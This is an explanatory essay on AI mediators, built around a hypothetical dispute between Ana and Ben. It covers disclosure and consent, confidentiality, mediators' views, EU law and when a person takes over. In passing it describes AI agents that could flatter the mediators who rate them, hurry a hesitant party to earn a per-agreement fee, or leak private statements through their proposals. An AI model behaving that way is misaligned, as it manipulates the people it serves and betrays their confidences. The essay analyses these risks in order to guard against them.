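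In Ana and Ben's case, even asking the model to "be fair" may favor one of them. Shi and colleagues found that prompts applying social pressure, such as threats, could make allocations more equal and less productive, and they scored the result as fairer. Ben would agree that it was fairer, but Ana wouldn't. Telling the model which divisions to calculate and how to label them is safer than asking it for a fair one.

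Any correction can introduce a new leaning, as the instruction to GPT-4.1 did, so the tester should repeat the swap test and the standards test after each change. The tester should run them on the product that Ana and Ben will use, because Klem and Peters found large differences between the chat service and the developer interface of the same model.

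## Consent, disclosure and handing the case to a person

Ana and Ben can still use a mediator that leans towards one fairness standard, as long as they know it does and feel free to reject its proposals. That depends on what the operator tells them before they start, and on whether a person can step in when the program shouldn't continue.

### What the parties should know first

The best-known US code for mediators is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution. Its first principle is *self-determination*, which means that each party makes free and informed choices about the process and the outcome. *Mediators Standards of Conduct* (2026), which follows the codes of several US state courts, requires mediators to tell the parties that mediation is consensual, that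 the mediator is impartial and can't impose a settlement, and that anyone may withdraw under the court's rules.

The Model Standards address "persons mediating" and have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them, so a software company could ignore them. They are still a good guide to what Ana and Ben should know.

| What the parties should know | Related duty of a human mediator | What could go wrong otherwise |
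|---|---|---|
| The mediator is a language model | Make training, experience and approach available | Ben assumes that somebody will notice if he is upset |
| Who runs it and who pays | Disclose conflicts of interest | Ana's firm is the operator's biggest customer |
| What happens to private statements | Pass nothing on without the speaker's consent | Ana learns the lowest number Ben would accept |
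| Which standard the proposals follow | Be impartial, and let the parties make informed choices | "42 days each" looks like a fact |
| They may refuse | Respect self-determination | Ben thinks the program has ruled against him |

The standard is the hardest item to explain. Most people wouldn't understand "We use the Nash solution," and saying "we would give you 42 days each" would make a proposal before anyone has agreed to hear one. The operator can instead use a different case to show Ana and Ben what each rule favors. Suppose two people share ten hours on a machine, and one earns $30 an hour and the other $10. Maximizing total earnings gives the first person all ten hours. Equalizing earnings gives that person two and a half hours, and each earns $75. The Nash solution gives them five hours each, worth $150 and $50.

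They should also agree to each part separately. Ben may want help talking to Ana but not want a program to propose numbers. If only one of them wants proposals, the mediator should make none, because the other can't forget a number after seeing it.

Here is a sample disclosure from an invented operator, Millbrook:

> This mediator is a computer program. Millbrook runs it, using another company's language model. You each pay $60, whether or not you settle. The program cannot decide your dispute. You can reject any proposal, leave at any time or ask for a person, and you don't have to give a reason. You may each talk to the program privately. It will not repeat or hint at what you say unless you allow it. Millbrook deletes these conversations after 60 days and does not train models on them. Its staff will read them only with your permission, or if someone may be in danger. A court might order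 Millbrook to hand them over. People disagree about what is fair, and the program can't settle that for you. If you both want proposals, it will show you several and name the rule behind each one. A person may take over at any point without telling you why. Please each tell us, separately, whether you agree to use this program, to talk to it privately, and to hear proposals.

The Model Standards say that a mediator can't personally guarantee that a choice is free and informed. But the program can check whether Ben has understood by asking him, "What happens if you reject every proposal?" If he thinks a judge will then impose one of them, he hasn't given informed consent.

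### Keeping private conversations private

Under the Model Standards, a mediator may not pass on what someone says in a private session, "directly or indirectly", without that person's consent. A program that also calculates proposals can disclose it indirectly through the numbers it proposes. Suppose Ben says in private that he could live with 36 days. The program never repeats this, but it proposes 48 days for Ana and 36 for him. Compared with the 41–43 division, Ben has lost $7,000 by being candid, and Ana can guess why his share fell.

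The mediator can avoid this by calculating proposals only from figures that both parties know. It can then put a proposal to each of them privately and announce a result only if both accept. If Ben accepts 43 days and Ana refuses, she hears only that they have no agreement, so she can't treat 43 as his new opening offer.

A model can also reveal what one party told it in private through the questions it asks the other. If it has just heard about Ben's $50,000 loan and then asks Ana whether she would mind Ben getting his days early, she may work out that he needs money. Running the two private interviews as separate conversations, and carrying over only sentences that the speaker has approved, would prevent most of this.

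The AI mediator's operator has a word-for-word record of what Ana and Ben said on its servers, whereas a human mediator may keep only a few notes. Lawmakers wrote most mediation confidentiality rules with human mediators in mind, so the operator should not promise that a court would treat its records like a human mediator's notes.

### What practising mediators told researchers

*MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. The mediators averaged 13.6 years' experience, mostly in workplace, family, business and small-claims disputes. They faced three difficulties throughout their work: unseen administrative and emotional labor, situations their training didn't cover, and having to steer people without any authority over them.

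Sixteen of the 21 were interested in AI help that didn't take over the session. Sophie, a divorce mediator, thought a program could tell people their chances in court, which she felt unable to do herself. But Lina described a case in which talks stalled around a settlement figure that an AI system had suggested. ChatGPT's figure did no such harm in the lease dispute that Myer Sankary mediated, perhaps because he kept it hidden while the parties bargained.

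The researchers then sketched three AI agents based on cases the mediators had found difficult, and considered how each might fail. They did not build or test the agents.

One proposed agent would help mediators plan a session and privately alert them if they departed from the plan. The idea came from a dispute between Central American and Armenian students, in which a junior mediator began chatting with the Central American students in Spanish slang and then judging them. The Armenian students withdrew. The agent would have flagged the slang, but the researchers argue that some of it helped build trust, and an agent that enforces a plan can't easily distinguish slang that builds trust from slang that doesn't.

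Another agent would display each side's position and the range where they might agree. The mediator in this case faced a lawyer who was posturing instead of negotiating. The display would show the lawyer's extreme demand as if it were sincere, making agreement look further away. If the mediator removed the demand, the others in the room would see the mediator taking sides.

The last agent would interview the parties for signs of partner violence and call for the mediation to stop if the risk seemed high. But one divorce mediator described clients who knowingly gave up legal advantages because they wanted to leave an abusive marriage quickly. Stopping the mediation could keep such clients married longer.

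Garcia Ayala and colleagues call the common difficulty a "prioritization challenge". The lead mediator, a co-mediator, the parties, the host institution and the paying client may all want different things, so an agent that puts one of them first will disappoint another. Payment can determine whom the agent puts first without anyone discussing it. An agent that mediators rate may learn to agree with mediators, and one that earns a fee per agreement may favor whoever can decide fastest. If Ana is ready to sign today and Ben wants to ask his accountant, an agent paid per agreement has an incentive to hurry Ben.

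The study is good evidence of what experienced mediators worry about, but not of how often an AI agent would cause these problems. The Model Standards also settle part of the priority question by putting the parties before the institution and the paying client. A mediator must not undermine the parties' self-determination for the sake of higher settlement rates or fees, or because of pressure from a court or provider. The mediator also should not accept a fee that depends on the result, which rules out charging per agreement. The standards don't settle whether to put Ana's values before Ben's, but labeled proposals let the mediator avoid choosing.

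### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution" (European Union, 2024). Alternative dispute resolution covers both arbitration and mediation.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a dispute resolution system as high-risk only if it is meant to help a body with the facts and the law, and that body's procedure has legal effects for the parties. Arbitration usually qualifies because awards are binding, but mediation that ends in a voluntary agreement does not. The outcome needs to bind only one side, and an operator can't avoid the classification simply by adding a human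 reviewer.

Under this reading, Ana and Ben's mediator would not be high-risk, because they can refuse its proposals and it divides days without applying any law. EU law allows them to ask a court later to make their agreement enforceable. The draft mentions this possibility but doesn't say whether it changes the classification. The draft also suggests that "voluntary" and "without legal effects" are closer in meaning than they are, since a signed settlement is usually a contract.

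The high-risk rules for this category do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) now gives 2 December 2027. The law that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 50 of the Act, which does not depend on the high-risk classification, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious.

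The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) will give consumers more protection in disputes with traders. A dispute resolution body that uses automated means in its decision-making must tell the parties in advance, and they may ask a qualified person to review the outcome. Member states must apply these rules from 20 September 2028, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The directive wouldn't cover Ana and Ben, who are not a consumer and a trader, but their mediator's operator could voluntarily offer the same notice and review.

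### Why mediation lacks the arbitrator's check

Human review is easier to arrange in arbitration. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a system for construction disputes between two parties who submit only documents. Both parties must opt in. The system summarizes their submissions, and they check the summaries for accuracy. It then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises if necessary and issues. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* adds that the developers trained the system on the reasoning in more than 1,500 construction cases. According to an American Arbitration Association fact sheet (2025), the system saves at least 35% of the cost and 20–25% of the time in such cases.

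A busy arbitrator may approve a draft too readily, but can at least check it against the contract, the evidence and the law. A reviewer has no such standard for Ana and Ben's agreement on 41 and 43 days. It is valid because they both accepted it, and a reviewer who prefers 42 days each has no authority to change it.

A reviewer who sees only the final agreement would also miss most of the mediator's influence. The program may have described the dispute as one about idle capacity, or asked Ben harder questions than Ana. Some of this would have happened in private conversations that the reviewer has no right to read. The parties are supposed to be the check on the mediator, but it may have influenced them.

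The arbitration system's first check does apply here, because Ana and Ben can correct the program's summary before it proposes anything. They could also agree that either may cancel within three days of signing, after talking to somebody else. Leaving the machine idle for those three days would cost them about $4,500 in total, but they can avoid this by starting with the 58 days that neither disputes. Sophie imagined a further check in which human mediators read the transcripts of AI-led sessions and step in only when there is a problem. That would require the parties' consent and a way of knowing when to call the mediator.

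### When a person should take over

A wide gap in power or information between the parties can be a reason to hand the case to a person. Ana and Ben have no such gap, but if only Ana knew what the machine earned, the program could ask for invoices. If Ana were also Ben's employer, invoices wouldn't help, because he might accept 30 days to keep his job. Mediators disagree about how far to intervene. Sophie told Garcia Ayala and colleagues that pushing people towards an agreement would be overstepping. Another mediator, Stephen, stepped in when a husband "wanted the wife on the street" and persuaded him to accept a fairer settlement. A person who takes over the case has to decide whether to intervene and answer for that decision.

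**Fear or coercion.** The Model Standards require a mediator who learns of domestic abuse to take appropriate steps, which may include ending the mediation. Abuse is hard to notice, even for people. One mediator thought a 30-minute session had gone well until the husband wrote afterwards that his wife was verbally abusive. A program that judges by tone could do worse, since an abuser may sound calm while a frightened partner sounds confused or hostile. Garcia Ayala and colleagues cite screening tools that detect as few as 30% of partner violence cases. The program should therefore ask each party in private what would happen if they refused, and hand the case to a person if the answer suggests fear.

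The handover must not reveal that answer, so Millbrook's disclosure says that a person may take over without explanation. That person should speak to the frightened party alone before deciding whether to stop the mediation, because that party may want a quick settlement.

An AI mediator should not treat a legal claim as just an opening demand. Suppose Ben says Ana still owes him $10,000 from last season and has the signed contract to prove it. A program looking for a compromise might suggest $5,000. Ben can choose to accept less than the law allows him, as the divorce clients did, but he should know what he is giving up. He needs a lawyer or an adviser to explain this, because a mediator who advised him would no longer be impartial.

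**An outcome that binds absent people.** If Ana and Ben were dividing 84 days with a child instead of a machine, every formula would count their payoffs but not the child's. They might both be happy to alternate days, even though the child would change homes every day. When AFCC, an association of family-court professionals, worked on revising the standards for family mediation, specialized groups considered domestic abuse, people without lawyers and "the voice of the child". A human mediator can arrange for someone to speak to the child, or refuse to help with a plan that ignores the child's interests.

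The program should stop making proposals if they change with the wording of a party's account. For example, rewriting Ben's account in better prose might get him five more days, when repeated runs on the same text normally differ by one or two. The Model Standards require a mediator who can't remain impartial to withdraw. The person who takes over shouldn't see the program's numbers before reaching their own, or they may repeat them.

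Some services will have nobody to hand a case to. They should say so in the disclosure, and the program should still stop when one of these signs appears.

### When the alternative is no mediator

Ana and Ben can afford a human mediator. If one charged $3,000, that would be about 2.4% of what they earn together under the 41–43 division, or about what they lose when the machine stands idle for two days. Two neighbors arguing over a $400 fence repair would not pay that much. Without a program, they would probably argue on their own or each consult a chatbot that had heard only one side.

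This argument for automation is old. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, trace online dispute resolution to the mid-1990s, when people began buying from distant strangers online. Courts and ordinary mediation were usually unavailable or impractical for their small disputes, so eBay built a largely automated process to resolve them. The Model Standards also encourage mediators to make their services accessible, including by offering reduced rates.

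The argument is persuasive for the neighbors. If the program's leaning shifts the settlement by 5%, one of them loses $20, which is a small price for ending the quarrel. They can also ignore the program and lose only the time they spent. But there isn't yet good evidence that AI mediation helps people settle, since Hale and Gratch's experiment was too small to show whether it does.

The argument is weaker when people have no mediator because they are poor. They are more likely to face a landlord or an employer with more money and better advice, and they may have rights they don't know about. A tenant who would have recovered a whole $900 deposit at a free tribunal could lose $450 by accepting an even split proposed by a program. A court could also use a cheap program as a reason to stop paying human mediators, and then defend the program by arguing that people have no alternative.

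An operator should find out what its users would do without the AI mediator. If they would give up or keep quarrelling over a small sum, an imperfect mediator is probably worth offering. If they could get free legal advice or a hearing, the mediator should tell them so before it proposes a settlement.
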